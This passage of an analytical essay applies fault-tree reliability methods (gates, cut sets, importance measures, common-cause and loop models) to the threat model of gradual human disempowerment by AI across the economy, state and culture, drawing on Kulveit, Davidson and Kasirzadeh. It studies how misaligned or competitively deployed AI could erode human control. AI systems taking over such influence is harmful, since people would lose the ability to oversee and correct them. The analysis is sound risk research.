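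In version B, the economy or the state fails if E1 occurs along with at least one of E2 and S2, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Culture fails with a probability of 0.25. The chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − (0.625 × 0.75), or about 0.531, and multiplying by 0.75 for the failure of recovery gives 0.398. That is 17 times the figure for version A, although the two trees have the same basic events with the same probabilities. (An analyst who mistook the two copies of E1 for separate events would get 0.012 for version A and 0.434 for version B, so the slip pushes the two answers in opposite directions.)

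The factor of 17 depends on the placeholder probability. If every basic event has a probability of 0.9, the top event has a probability of 0.58 in version A and 0.97 in version B, less than a twofold difference. If every basic event has a probability of 0.1, the top event is about 2,900 times as likely in version B as in version A. So the choice of gate matters far more to someone who thinks each of these events is unlikely than to someone who thinks each is nearly certain, and low probabilities for the basic events aren't enough to dismiss the top event.

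### Where to intervene

The minimal path sets also differ:

| Version A (AND between domains) | Version B (OR between domains) |
|---|---|
| {E1} | {R1, R2} |
| {E2} | {E1, C1} |
| {S2} | {E1, C2} |
| {C1} | {E2, S2, C1} |
| {C2} | {E2, S2, C2} |
| {R1, R2} | |

If version A is right, reformers can concentrate on whichever of the five necessary conditions is easiest to prevent. A movement that kept parliaments and courts effective would prevent the top event even if AI did all the work and wrote all the books. In version B, people could still be disempowered through the economy or culture despite that movement's success. Reformers would have to block every domain's branch, or ensure that people notice a loss of influence in time and can act together to reverse it. The second option corresponds to {R1, R2}, the only path set that the two versions share.

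Path sets show what would prevent the top event for certain, but most policies only make an event less likely. When prevention is only partial, engineers use *importance measures*, which rank basic events by how much they matter to the top event. Lambert (1975), in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, wrote a computer program to calculate several of these measures and used the rankings to find weak points in a design and the best places for sensors. The program can also use relative failure data, such as "this valve fails twice as often as that pump". This helps somewhat with a subject that has no failure rates, though somebody would still have to judge whether E2 is twice as likely as S2.

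This section uses two importance measures from Lambert's thesis. An event's *Birnbaum importance* is roughly how much a change in its probability would change the probability of the top event. Precisely, it is the top event's probability if the event is certain, minus the top event's probability if the event is impossible. An event's *Fussell-Vesely importance* is roughly the share of the total risk that involves the event. Precisely, it is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs, divided by the probability of the top event.

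Take E1 in version B. If E1 is certain, some domain fails unless E2 and S2 both stay away and culture holds, so the probability of a failure is 1 − (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.8125. Multiplying by 0.75 for recovery gives 0.609. If E1 is impossible, only culture can fail, and the result is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.188. The difference is 0.422, which is E1's Birnbaum importance. For the Fussell-Vesely measure, the cut sets that contain E1 have a combined probability of 0.375 × 0.75 = 0.281, which is 71 per cent of 0.398. The same method gives the other values:

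| Event | Birnbaum, A | Fussell-Vesely, A | Birnbaum, B | Fussell-Vesely, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.422 | 0.71 |
| E2 or S2 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.141 | 0.47 |
| C1 or C2 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.234 | 0.47 |
| R1 or R2 | 0.016 | 0.67 | 0.266 | 0.67 |

In version A, reducing the probability of any necessary condition does three times as much good as the same reduction in R1 or R2. In version B, R1 and R2 matter more than every other event except E1. Lowering the probability of R1 from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce the total of 0.398 by about 0.027, while the same change to S2 would reduce it by only 0.014. An advocate of stronger political checks and an advocate of better monitoring could agree on every basic event and probability and still recommend different priorities because they drew this one gate differently.

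E2 and C1 have the same Fussell-Vesely importance in version B, but C1 has a higher Birnbaum importance, which a policymaker who looked only at shares of the risk would miss. If people keep control through ownership, the state branch can still cause the top event via E1 and S2, but preventing C1 closes the cultural branch completely.

E1 ranks first, or equal first, on both measures in both versions. That alone doesn't justify keeping human labour necessary, because neither measure accounts for cost or feasibility (Lambert discusses cost constraints separately). Preventing E1 would mean giving up much of what automation could produce, and every country would have an incentive to defect. Davidson thinks preventing it would probably be a bad idea anyway once there was strong evidence that AI systems had the right aims.

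The high ranking of recovery in version B also needs a caveat, because the tree contains only two reasons why recovery might fail. It leaves out lost skills and the cost of removing AI systems. Adding R3, "no workable means of recovery remain", with a probability of 0.5 would give 0.465 for version B. Preventing R1 and R2 would then no longer be enough, so the path set would also have to include R3.

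### Which gate does the literature support?

Part of the disagreement is about language. Losing influence "over the economy, the state and culture" could mean losing it over all three or over any one of them. If an analyst counts the loss of any one domain as the top event, the gate is OR by definition, and no evidence is needed. If the top event is a loss of influence over civilisation as a whole, evidence is needed to establish whether one failed domain would be enough to cause it.

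Davidson's objections amount to a case for an AND gate. If people remain much richer than the AI systems, he expects them to keep their influence over culture too, because they will pay for what they want. He allows that strongly anti-human cultures could develop if people had already lost both their economic power and their legal protections. In the tree, culture would then fail only after the other two domains had failed. He also finds it hard to see how the people in charge of leading states and AI companies could lose power if AI systems have the right aims. These people are few, deal with one another repeatedly, and would have truthful AI advisers to warn them.

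Kulveit disagrees about how much those people control. He argues that the nominal head of a large organisation is often more like its servant, and that an institution's AI systems will serve the institution's interests. His example is again Britain, where officials do many things in the king's name. Another reader of Davidson's post objected that British kings didn't lose their power through subtle drift. Parliament's supporters fought and executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to defy Parliament. This weakens the analogy but not the wider point, since someone can clearly keep a title after losing the power that once went with it.

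Chin and colleagues give a more general reason to think that several things would have to fail together. They say humanity has historically been resilient because it had many parts whose failures were uncorrelated. If one country's institutions decayed, others carried on. The same reasoning applies to domains, and it supports both using an AND gate and multiplying the probabilities. But this describes the past, and many countries might now buy their AI systems from the same few companies, which could make their failures correlated.

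*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) looks more like support for OR. It models gradual loss of control as a single economic chain in which AI systems become generally capable, people use them widely, the systems displace human labour, and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. Neither the state nor culture appears as a separate condition. However, it also says that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing AI's integration into society and making sure that people's socioeconomic needs are met. Presumably a government would have to do much of this. If a working state could break the chain this way, the economic failure isn't sufficient by itself, and the diagram omits the state's failure.

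Kulveit and colleagues' work could suggest either an AND gate or an OR gate. Using the state or culture to protect people's economic power treats the domains as backups for one another, like the two pumps on the launch pad, so they belong under an AND gate. But corporate lobbying could disable the backups too, and a reader could mistake this spread of failure for an OR gate.

Their reasoning fits an AND gate better. The last of their six claims is that people would probably end up disempowered if these systems became increasingly misaligned with human interests, especially in a correlated way. Correlation raises the risk only when several failures have to coincide. Under an OR gate it would slightly lower the risk, because failures that cluster together leave more occasions on which nothing fails. So their argument is closest to version A without the assumption of independence. The figure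 of 0.023 is then much too low, but the error comes from multiplying the probabilities as if the failures were independent, not from the AND gate.

A middle position is that a society could survive the failure of one domain but not of two. With a combination gate that needs any two of the three, the probability is 0.141. E1 is in every minimal cut set, because any two domains must include the economy or the state, and neither can fail without E1. E1 might also be necessary in version B. Davidson reads Kulveit and colleagues as saying that the old limit on ruinous ideologies disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete. An analyst who accepted this could add E1 to the cultural branch, making it a necessary condition whichever gate joined the domains. The addition is debatable, since people with jobs could presumably also lose their hold on a culture that AI systems wrote and distributed.

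### Published lists of preconditions

Several authors have tried to list what disempowerment or a wider AI catastrophe would require, but their lists don't translate directly into basic events. Kulveit and colleagues' six claims are premises of an argument, and a premise need not be a cause. The first is that societal systems currently serve human preferences fairly well. If an analyst put this under an AND gate as a basic event, the tree would imply that people could protect themselves by making their institutions worse.

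Sienicki and Sienicki list capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, along with weak safeguards, as properties that could let an AI system cause a catastrophe by its own actions. They say the list is not a checklist, because a system with little autonomy could still help a malicious user. For gradual disempowerment they sketch a sequence instead: people transfer important authority to AI, their own agency erodes, and they then lose any realistic means of restoring it. They say that each step needs its own evidence, and that blocking one step reduces the risk from that pathway but may leave others open. In a fault tree, this roughly means that an AND gate joins the steps within each pathway and an OR gate joins the pathways.

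*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises another list, from a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It includes manipulation by AI assistants, threats to security, surveillance and declining trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. In the scenario, these harms slowly converge until society collapses irreversibly. An analyst would still have to decide how many of them are needed to cause the collapse. The length of such a list can also mislead, because every extra cause under an OR gate raises the calculated probability and every extra condition under an AND gate lowers it. A scenario may therefore look improbable largely because its author listed many conditions under an AND gate.

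Jedlička's main complaint is that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and depict societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, both for and against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. In the illustrative tree, such opposition would make R1 and R2 less likely. It could also lower the probability of S2 by acting much earlier, for example through a strike that kept political checks in place. Putting all resistance under "recovery" would therefore understate what it can do. But Jedlička's historical analogies show only that societies often push back against a technology, and even a large movement can fail.

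Adding misalignment as a precondition would change the tree most. Misalignment means that AI systems have aims their developers or users didn't intend. Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misalignment or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If he is right, the analyst should add an event M, "AI systems are misaligned", to the AND gate beneath the top event. Giving M a probability of 0.5 would halve the total in both versions of the tree, to 0.012 and 0.199. More importantly, version B would gain a necessary condition, and solving alignment would prevent the top event under either gate.

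Kulveit replies that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment could happen anyway, so M is not necessary. If it means doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he accepts that alignment would prevent disempowerment. But M then covers almost every AI system that a company or government might build, including ones that work exactly as their owners intended.

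## What happens when the branches share causes and feed one another?

The calculations for the worked tree assumed that its basic events are independent, and the tree runs in only one direction, from causes up to the top event. Both assumptions are doubtful for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same pressures act on the economy, the state and culture, and that losing influence in one domain worsens the losses in the others. Engineers have encountered both problems in pumps and power supplies, but their remedies only partly apply to societies.

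### One cause, several failures

The most common way to allow for shared causes is the *beta-factor model*. It assigns a fraction of each component's failures, called β, to causes that disable all the similar components together, and treats the remaining failures as independent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three branches each have a failure probability of 0.1 and that the top event requires all three to fail. If they are independent, the probability is 0.1³, or 0.001. Now let β be 0.2. Each branch's 0.1 splits into 0.02 for the shared cause and 0.08 for causes of its own. All three fail if the shared cause occurs or, when it doesn't, if each fails separately:

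0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08³ = 0.0205

This is about twenty times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth branch that also has to fail would reduce the independent figure tenfold, but would lower the figure that includes the shared cause only from 0.0205 to 0.0200. The gap is wider for reliable components. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, three components each fail once in 1,000 times. If just 1 per cent of those failures are shared, the chance of losing all three rises from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

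Under an OR gate, the chance that at least one of the three branches fails drops slightly, from 0.271 to 0.237, when the branches are correlated.

Engineers estimate β from records of how often similar components have failed together. Nobody has such records for economies and states, so an analyst has to guess β, and the result depends almost entirely on that guess. A β of 0.05 gives 0.0059, while a β of 0.5 gives 0.0501. The model also assumes that a shared cause affects either every branch or none. But AI might displace workers and officials while audiences still preferred human musicians. A shared cause that affects only two of the three branches requires a more elaborate model, with more numbers to guess.

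### What could the domains have in common?

One possible shared cause is that AI becomes cheaper than people in every domain. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a human expert takes years to train, while a developer can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for people, and AI systems carry few equivalent costs. A ministry or a film studio weighs much the same costs as a factory.

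But AI might become cheaper than people at very different times in different jobs. Stamatelatos and colleagues define common cause failures as ones that happen together or within a fairly short interval. If AI replaced judges thirty years after it replaced clerks, people would have decades of warning and would still control the courts in the meantime. Expectations could shorten the interval, because firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle, in which expecting automation makes it more likely. Some people will also pay extra for a human judge or singer, so a lower price may not be enough to make them choose AI.

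The other candidate for a shared cause is competition, which puts firms and states at a disadvantage if they keep people in jobs that their rivals give to AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that these general incentives "will likely apply to each individual system independently". In reliability engineering, this would be nearly the opposite of independence, because one incentive acting on three systems is a reason to expect them to fail together.

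There is a complication, though. Competition between firms and between states already exists, and a condition that is certain to hold can't make failures coincide. It only makes each of them more likely. What links the branches is uncertainty about how intense the competition will become. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a race so intense that each branch fails with probability 0.55, and that otherwise each fails with probability 0.05. Each branch still has an overall failure probability of 0.1, but the chance that all three fail is

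0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.017

This is 17 times the independent figure, even though the race leaves each branch with a nearly even chance of surviving. A common cause can matter a great deal without being sufficient for any of the failures.

A tree reveals such causes only if somebody has put them in. Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that no automated method can find them from the tree alone, because they lie outside it. Experts have to go through the cut sets and ask which events have a weakness in common, and this is an informal exercise. Once they have found a shared cause, they replace each event it affects with an OR gate over the shared cause and the event's own causes, and the algebra then finds the consequences. (An analyst who does this shouldn't also count the same cause in β.)

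Shared causes can drastically reduce the number of events needed to produce the top event. In version A of the worked tree, where all three domains have to fail, every minimal cut set has six events. Suppose cheap AI is enough to make human labour unnecessary and to give AI systems most of the production of culture. Suppose also that intense competition is enough to defeat ownership, political checks and people's choice of culture, and to stop people coordinating a recovery. Then cheap AI and intense competition form a minimal cut set of two events. A movement that protects parliament from every other danger no longer prevents the top event, because competition can still defeat parliament's checks.

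"Enough" is a strong assumption. Tom Davidson, whose objections supplied several of that tree's events, would presumably deny that competition strips owners of control. Competition can also protect people, as when parties compete for votes. The version with the uncertain race is more plausible, but it needs conditional probabilities, which cut sets don't contain.

### Loops that engineers have to cut

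In a nuclear power plant, the pumps that supply cooling water need electricity, and the electrical equipment needs cooling water. Yang, Han and Jin discuss this circular dependency in *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making* (PSA stands for probabilistic safety assessment). An analyst who traces a power failure down the fault tree reaches a water failure, and below that finds the power failure again. Most programs that generate cut sets can't process such a tree.

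A simplified version of their example shows how to remove the loop. Let P be a power failure and W a water failure. Power fails if its own hardware fails (p), or if the water fails and so does a backup water supply (b). Water fails if its own hardware fails (w) or if the power does:

P = p + b·W

W = w + P

Substituting the second equation into the first gives P = p + b·w + b·P. The last term describes a power failure that requires the power to have failed already. It adds no new way for a failure to begin, so the analyst deletes it and keeps P = p + b·w. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the same remedy as a rule for drawing the tree. When tracing the failure of one system into another, the analyst includes only the second system's internal failures, not those caused by the first.

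Breaking the loops in a large model takes a lot of work. *Identifying and resolving circular logic in fault trees* (2013) describes a model in which analysts created or changed about seventy links between support systems to break all the loops. Jung and Han (2005), in *Development of an analytical method to break logical loops*, warn that cutting loops inconsistently by hand could be a major source of uncertainty in fault tree analysis.

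Yang and colleagues show that cutting loops carelessly can distort a fault tree's results. They solved a sample reactor model with five loops in three ways. Two exact methods agreed, but the conventional method, in which the analyst redraws the tree without the awkward connections, gave incorrect cut sets. In the correct cut sets, a lack of cooling caused a loss of power only if the backup water supply failed and there was also a fault in the compressed-air system that the main water supply depended on. The conventional method left out the air fault, so its cut sets implied that losing the backup could cause a loss of power while the main water supply was still working. It overrated the importance of the backup and underrated that of the power system's own hardware.

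An analyst of society could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose companies weaken a parliament as they grow richer, and the weakened parliament then lets them grow richer still. If the analyst deletes one of these connections to make the tree drawable, either political reform or economic reform will look less useful than it is. The recovery branch is especially vulnerable to this mistake. *Breaking the logic loop to complete the Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, on the N Reactor at Hanford in Washington state, notes that the reactor's normal operating system was also the first that would respond to an accident. Similarly, the parliaments, courts and newspapers that would have to restore human influence are among the institutions that might lose it.

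### When the cause has gone and the failure remains

Even an exact cut can give the wrong answer if causes come and go. Porotsky (2016), in *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops*, studies two linked failures, A and B. Each can be caused by its own shock, or by the other failure if the link from that failure is active. If both links are active and neither shock is now present, the equations have two consistent solutions, one in which neither failure exists and one in which both exist and keep each other going.

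Which of the two occurs depends on the system's history. If no shock ever occurred, both systems work. If a shock caused A, and the links became active before somebody repaired the original fault, then A has already caused B, and B sustains A after the repair. The usual loop-cutting method gives "no failure" in both cases, because it uses only the basic events present at the end.

Porotsky proves that this ambiguity can't arise if the tree uses only AND and OR gates and no basic event is ever repaired. A broken valve may stay broken, but social shocks often pass. A financial crisis might let AI companies buy enough political influence to write the rules for their own industry, and those rules might keep them rich and influential long after the crisis had ended. If disempowerment is permanent in this way, the deleted loop makes it so. A tree without that loop would show how the loss could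 begin but not why it lasted, and the top event in the worked tree is about whether people can recover.

Loops between social systems also differ from the loop between power and water because they can build up gradually. In the Boolean equations, a second pass around the loop adds nothing, since a failed system can't fail any further. But if a company uses its wealth to win a small change in the law, and that change brings it a little more wealth to spend on winning another, each pass makes things worse.

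### Gates that remember the order

*Dynamic fault trees* partly address the problem of time. An ordinary AND gate ignores the order of its inputs, but order can decide whether a system survives. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a switch that brings in a spare when a component fails. The spare is useless if the switch breaks before the component does, but the system is unaffected if the switch breaks after bringing in the spare. A *priority-AND gate* captures this because its output occurs only if its inputs occur in a given order.

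For disempowerment, the two inputs might be "people can no longer strike or refuse orders" and "the government tries to abolish elections". Workers and soldiers may be able to stop the attempt if it comes first, but not if they have already lost their power to refuse. The analyst would then list *cut sequences*, which are cut sets that also specify the order in which the events must occur.

A *spare gate* represents a component with one or more reserves, such as a tax office that keeps some trained people in case its AI systems have to be shut down. Each reserve has a *dormancy factor* between 0 and 1 that multiplies its failure rate while it is idle. This suits a spare tyre, which wears more slowly than one on the road. But officials who never practise a skill tend to lose it faster than those who use it every day, so their dormancy factor would have to be greater than 1. The standard definition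 doesn't allow that, so a tree built with that definition would overstate the value of an unused human reserve.

The third addition, a *functional-dependency gate*, makes several events occur as soon as a trigger does. For example, the loss of one power supply stops both of a computer's processors. A hostile change of control at a company could be such a trigger if that company alone supplied the AI systems that advised ministries, managed investments and selected the news. Some versions of the gate only raise the failure rates of the dependent events. These versions suit the domains better, because losing economic influence probably makes losing political influence more likely without guaranteeing it.

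These gates still treat each event as something that has either happened or not. A priority-AND gate records that one event came before another, but not whether they were a week or forty years apart, although Ruijters and Stoelinga describe other extensions that can include durations. The gate's informal definition also doesn't settle whether the output should occur if the second input occurs, is repaired and occurs again. The same ambiguity would arise if a government failed in its first attempt to abolish elections and tried again once strikes had become harmless. Ruijters and Stoelinga's formal definition leaves out events that depend on themselves, even indirectly, so loops are still excluded.

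### More than two states

*Multi-state fault trees* let a component have states other than working and failed. The simplest approach, which *Towards the Formal Performance Analysis of Multistate Coherent Systems* (2021) credits to Caldarola, gives each state of a component its own true-or-false variable. Human influence over the courts could then be "strong", "weakened" or "lost". The analyst also has to rule out impossible combinations, since the courts can't be in two of these states at once. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013) points out that a correct fault tree needs a non-standard gate to do this.

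Intermediate states let analysts ask more specific questions. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) distinguishes failed guidance systems from degraded ones that still offer some functions. It calculates the risk of failure without prior degradation separately from the risk of failure after degradation. A similar division could separate a sudden AI takeover from a gradual loss of human influence within a single analysis. It could also give the risk of losing that influence completely within, say, ten years of the first serious weakening, which is probably more useful to a government than the total lifetime risk.

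Some of these trees also include decline and repair. In *Maintenance of Smart Buildings using Fault Trees* (2018), components degrade through a series of levels, inspectors order a repair when they find a component below a threshold, and one component's failure can speed up the decline of others. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a tree in which two pumps can each be working, slow or stopped. The system fails if either pump stops or both become slow, and a slow pump makes the other more likely to fail.

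The slow pumps come quite close to Kulveit and colleagues' picture of domains that drag one another down. But the gates are a small part of such a model, which consists mostly of a list of the system's possible states and the rates at which it moves between them. Three domains with ten levels of influence each have 1,000 combined states, and somebody would have to supply the rates. Standard cut sets are also less informative once components can recover, because they don't show how the system changes over time. Reactor engineers are still extending trees in this direction. For instance, Tolo and Andrews's *D2T2 Analysis Of Loss of Main Feed Water Accident* applies a "dynamic and dependent" theory of trees to a reactor accident because dynamic systems can violate the standard assumptions.

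### Two domains and two shocks

A small invented model shows what a gate can miss. Human influence in each of two domains starts at its maximum of 0.7. Each year, influence in a domain falls by 0.05 if influence in the other is below 0.6, and otherwise rises by 0.05 up to the maximum. Both updates use the previous year's values. In year 0, a shock reduces influence in the first domain only.

| Year | Shock to 0.55: first domain | Second domain | Shock to 0.40: first domain | Second domain |
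|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After the smaller shock, the first domain returns to 0.60 before it does the second much harm, and both recover fully by year 3. After the larger shock, the first domain also improves for three years, but it stays below 0.60 for so long that the second domain falls below 0.60 too. Each then lowers the other until both reach zero.

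A gate whose input is "influence in the first domain falls below 0.6" records the same event in the history that recovers and the one that ends in collapse. Watching the first domain wouldn't help much either, because the difference between the histories is in the other domain. Influence in the first domain is 0.55 both in year 0 of the history that recovers and in year 3 of the one that ends in collapse, where it has been rising every year.

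Defining the event as "falls below 0.45" would separate recovery from collapse here, but the analyst could find that cut-off only by running the model, and it changes with conditions. The domains recover from a shock to 0.50, while a shock to 0.45 leaves them alternating between 0.55 and 0.60 forever, which is an artefact of the one-year steps. If the second domain is at 0.60 when the shock comes, a fall to 0.50 in the first is enough to destroy both. If domains regain 0.10 a year instead of 0.05, they recover even from the shock to 0.40.

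The worked tree gives recovery its own branch, but in the model, whether recovery is possible depends on when people attempt it and how much influence they can restore at once. A single event called "recovery fails" leaves out both. In year 3 of the collapse, a reform that restored 0.05 of influence in each domain would bring both up to 0.60, and they would then recover by themselves. By year 10 both have fallen to 0.20, so a reform would have to restore 0.40 in each to reach the same level.

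The model's tipping point follows from the rule that a domain below 0.6 harms its neighbour, so it is not evidence that real societies have one. With a different rule, the model could recover from every shock or from none. In the model, the same connection restores a damaged domain when its neighbour is healthy and damages it further when its neighbour is weak. This is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' argument that harm spreads between social systems as readily as help. Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its economic power to influence government policy and public attitudes.

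### Small harms and a trigger

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose scenario of slowly converging harms Jedlička summarises, proposes a hypothesis with a similar structure in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most discussion of existential risk from AI concerns what she calls *decisive* risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her *accumulative* hypothesis is instead that a series of smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

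Her scenario is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and household devices have become entry points for criminals. When massive blackouts strike, unstable financial markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments occupied with crises at home fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society in better condition would presumably have survived the same blackouts.

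The two-domain model can reproduce this pattern. If a run of small harms alone lowers the second domain to 0.60, that domain recovers in two years. If a shock alone lowers the first domain to 0.50, both domains are back at 0.70 in four years. But if the shock arrives while the second domain is still at 0.60, both collapse, whereas they recover if it arrives two years later, when the second domain has recovered from the small harms.

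An AND gate can combine "resilience is low" with "a trigger occurs", but "low" would have to mean low enough for that particular trigger at that moment, which puts nearly all of the explanation inside one input. A list of triggers would also be of limited use for prevention. If engineers made blackouts much rarer, a fragile society might still collapse after a banking crisis or an epidemic. Vulnerability is the better target for prevention, but a standard tree can only show it as present or absent.

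Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and suggests using simulations to develop the hypothesis. She also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it depicts more realistically how risks interact. That is a good reason to study the interactions, but it doesn't answer the objection about prediction. A model with many connections of unknown strength can produce either recovery or collapse, as even a model with two domains can, and its realism doesn't help predict which until somebody has measured the connections.

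Vredenburgh uses this distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of the ways humanity might survive AI must become more complicated once it includes accumulative mechanisms.

Accumulative risk differs somewhat from gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in blackouts, riots and war, so an analyst could date the collapse and use it as a top event with little dispute. Gradual disempowerment, at least in its relative form, might be a steady decline in human influence with no trigger or collapse. In the two-domain model, that influence would fall from 0.55 towards zero with no shock after the first year, while every other measure of national success rose.

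## What happened when this kind of logic was applied to schools, organisations and states?

In the early 1970s Kent Stephens, at Brigham Young University, began drawing fault trees for "behavioral systems", meaning systems made up mostly of people, such as schools and training programmes. Stephens (1974), in *A Fault Tree Approach to Analysis of Behavioral Systems*, kept the engineers' method largely intact. But a school has no blueprint, and nobody records failure rates for its parts, so Stephens faced two of the difficulties that arise in analysing gradual disempowerment.

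Some American educators took up the idea. The Alameda County School Department in California published a report on fault trees as a tool for educational planning, and *Fault Tree Analysis as a Planning and Management Tool* (Witkin, 1977) described a case study. *Fault Tree Analysis: An Operations Research Tool* (Barker and Petersen, 1984), a conference paper on training, explains the procedure more fully.

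### Trees without AND gates

The analyst first lists the system's mission, the functions the mission requires and the tasks within each function. The top event is failure of the mission or of one crucial task. Every box below it must contain the words "Failure of ... because of ..." or an equivalent. One box might read "failure of the reading programme because of failure of teacher training", and the box beneath it "failure of teacher training because of too few trainers". Barker and Petersen advise finishing each level before starting the next and stopping at causes that someone could fix, which might take two levels on one branch and twelve on another.

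Experts rank the events at each level by judgement instead of using failure rates. The highest-ranked events form a "strategic path" down the tree, which gets attention first. Stephens also designed a computer program to calculate relative probabilities, but Barker and Petersen thought analysts could learn much of what they needed from a tree of fewer than 300 events just by looking at it.

Barker and Petersen, citing an earlier paper by Stephens, Wood and Barker, report that behavioural systems need AND gates much less often than hardware does, and "in most cases not at all".

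This has large consequences for the logic. If a tree contains only OR gates, it reduces to

T = A + B + C + ...

however many levels the analyst has drawn. Every basic event is enough to cause the top event alone, so every minimal cut set has one member. There is only one minimal path set, which contains all the basic events, so the only sure way to prevent the failure is to prevent everything. The levels still group the causes under headings, but the gates no longer add any information. The tree has become a sorted list.

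Taken literally, the list is also very pessimistic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school's tree has 300 independent basic events, each with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in a given year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the school eliminated half of the causes, the chance would still be 78 per cent. Few schools are that fragile, because they have backups. When textbooks arrive late, the teacher finds last year's copies and some parents read to their children at home. In a fault tree, backups like these belong under an AND gate.

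So the shortage of AND gates may reflect how people drew the trees more than how schools work. Analysts using the wording "Failure of ... because of ..." name one cause at a time, and aren't prompted to consider what else would have had to go wrong. A disempowerment tree drawn by the same rule would join the economy, the state and culture with an OR gate, without any argument for that choice, even though it is disputed.

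The lists may still have been useful. Barker and Petersen report that staff who saw a finished tree often suggested excellent improvements. They also tell the analyst to look harder at any event that appears in several branches, which is an informal search for common causes. They recommend the method where people can't agree on what success would be, and people probably couldn't agree on that for human influence. But ten years after Stephens's overview, these advocates still called the method's potential for such uses "relatively untested".

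### A tree somebody else has already drawn

In 1973, W. G. Johnson produced the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) for the US Atomic Energy Commission. Johnson supplied the causes himself instead of asking each analyst to think of them. The NRI Foundation, which publishes material on the method, explains that he drew the tree as a graphical index to a 450-page text on safety management. A later manual condensed the text into 42 pages of questions.

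According to the textbook chapter *Management Oversight and Risk Tree*, the MORT chart has about 1,500 items, and investigators use it mainly after accidents. They go through the branches and, for each item, ask whether that part of the organisation's control was adequate. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes MORT as part of a wider change in safety thinking. Earlier theories had attributed accidents to unsafe acts and unsafe conditions where workers used machines, while MORT directed attention to the managers who controlled those conditions.

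A ready-made tree partly solves the problem of the forgotten valve, since an investigator who has never thought about maintenance budgets will find them on the chart. But whoever makes the chart has to know what to include. Johnson could draw on decades of industrial accidents, while an equivalent chart for disempowerment would contain whatever its makers already believed.

According to SAFTENG's *Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT)*, the method also assumes that a failure results from oversights or omissions, either in the management system or in the specific controls that should have prevented the event. That is reasonable for a reactor site, which has managers whose job is to prevent accidents. An economy has no such managers, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose influence even while every firm was well managed by its own standards.

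The evidence that MORT works is thin. *MORT (Management Oversight and Risk Tree) based risk management* reports that it gained wide acceptance, and SAFTENG now calls it something of a "lost art", but its popularity, past or present, doesn't show whether it prevented accidents. Its design is also a problem, because an investigator with 1,500 questions could find something inadequate in almost any organisation, including those that have never had an accident. To learn which inadequacies matter, somebody would have to ask the same questions about organisations that had accidents and organisations that didn't.

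### Hospitals, street lights and child protection

Later users of fault trees in public services mostly analysed narrower events. The best evaluation is from a children's hospital in Philadelphia. In *Determining preventability of pediatric readmissions using fault tree analysis*, Jonas, Devon and colleagues (2016) describe an online tree that doctors used to classify why patients had come back within 15 days. The doctors answered a series of questions to reach one of 18 root causes, eight of which counted as potentially preventable. Of 7,252 discharges, 248 led to a readmission, and the doctors judged 15 of those potentially preventable. The most common reason was that the hospital had sent the child home too soon. A second review of 50 cases reached the same root cause in 44.

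The hospital had 248 readmissions to sort, and each review took only about 20 minutes. The agreement is also good, but two doctors who follow the same questions may agree because the questions lead them to the same answer, whether or not it is correct. The tree also gives each case one root cause, so if a readmission happened only because of both an early discharge and a missed phone call, the tree would record just one of them.

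Grout used trees to redesign a service instead of diagnosing it. Grout (2003), in *Preventing medical errors by designing benign failures*, draws one tree for "patient scalded while bathing" and another for the harmless event "no water". A valve that shuts off when the water is too hot moves the cause from the first tree to the second. The mistake still happens, but now it leaves the patient dry. Something similar might be possible with institutions. If a law made an AI system's authority lapse unless officials renewed it every year, inattention would lead to an interruption in service, not a permanent transfer of power. (Officials could of course renew it without thinking, in which case the valve would be stuck open.)

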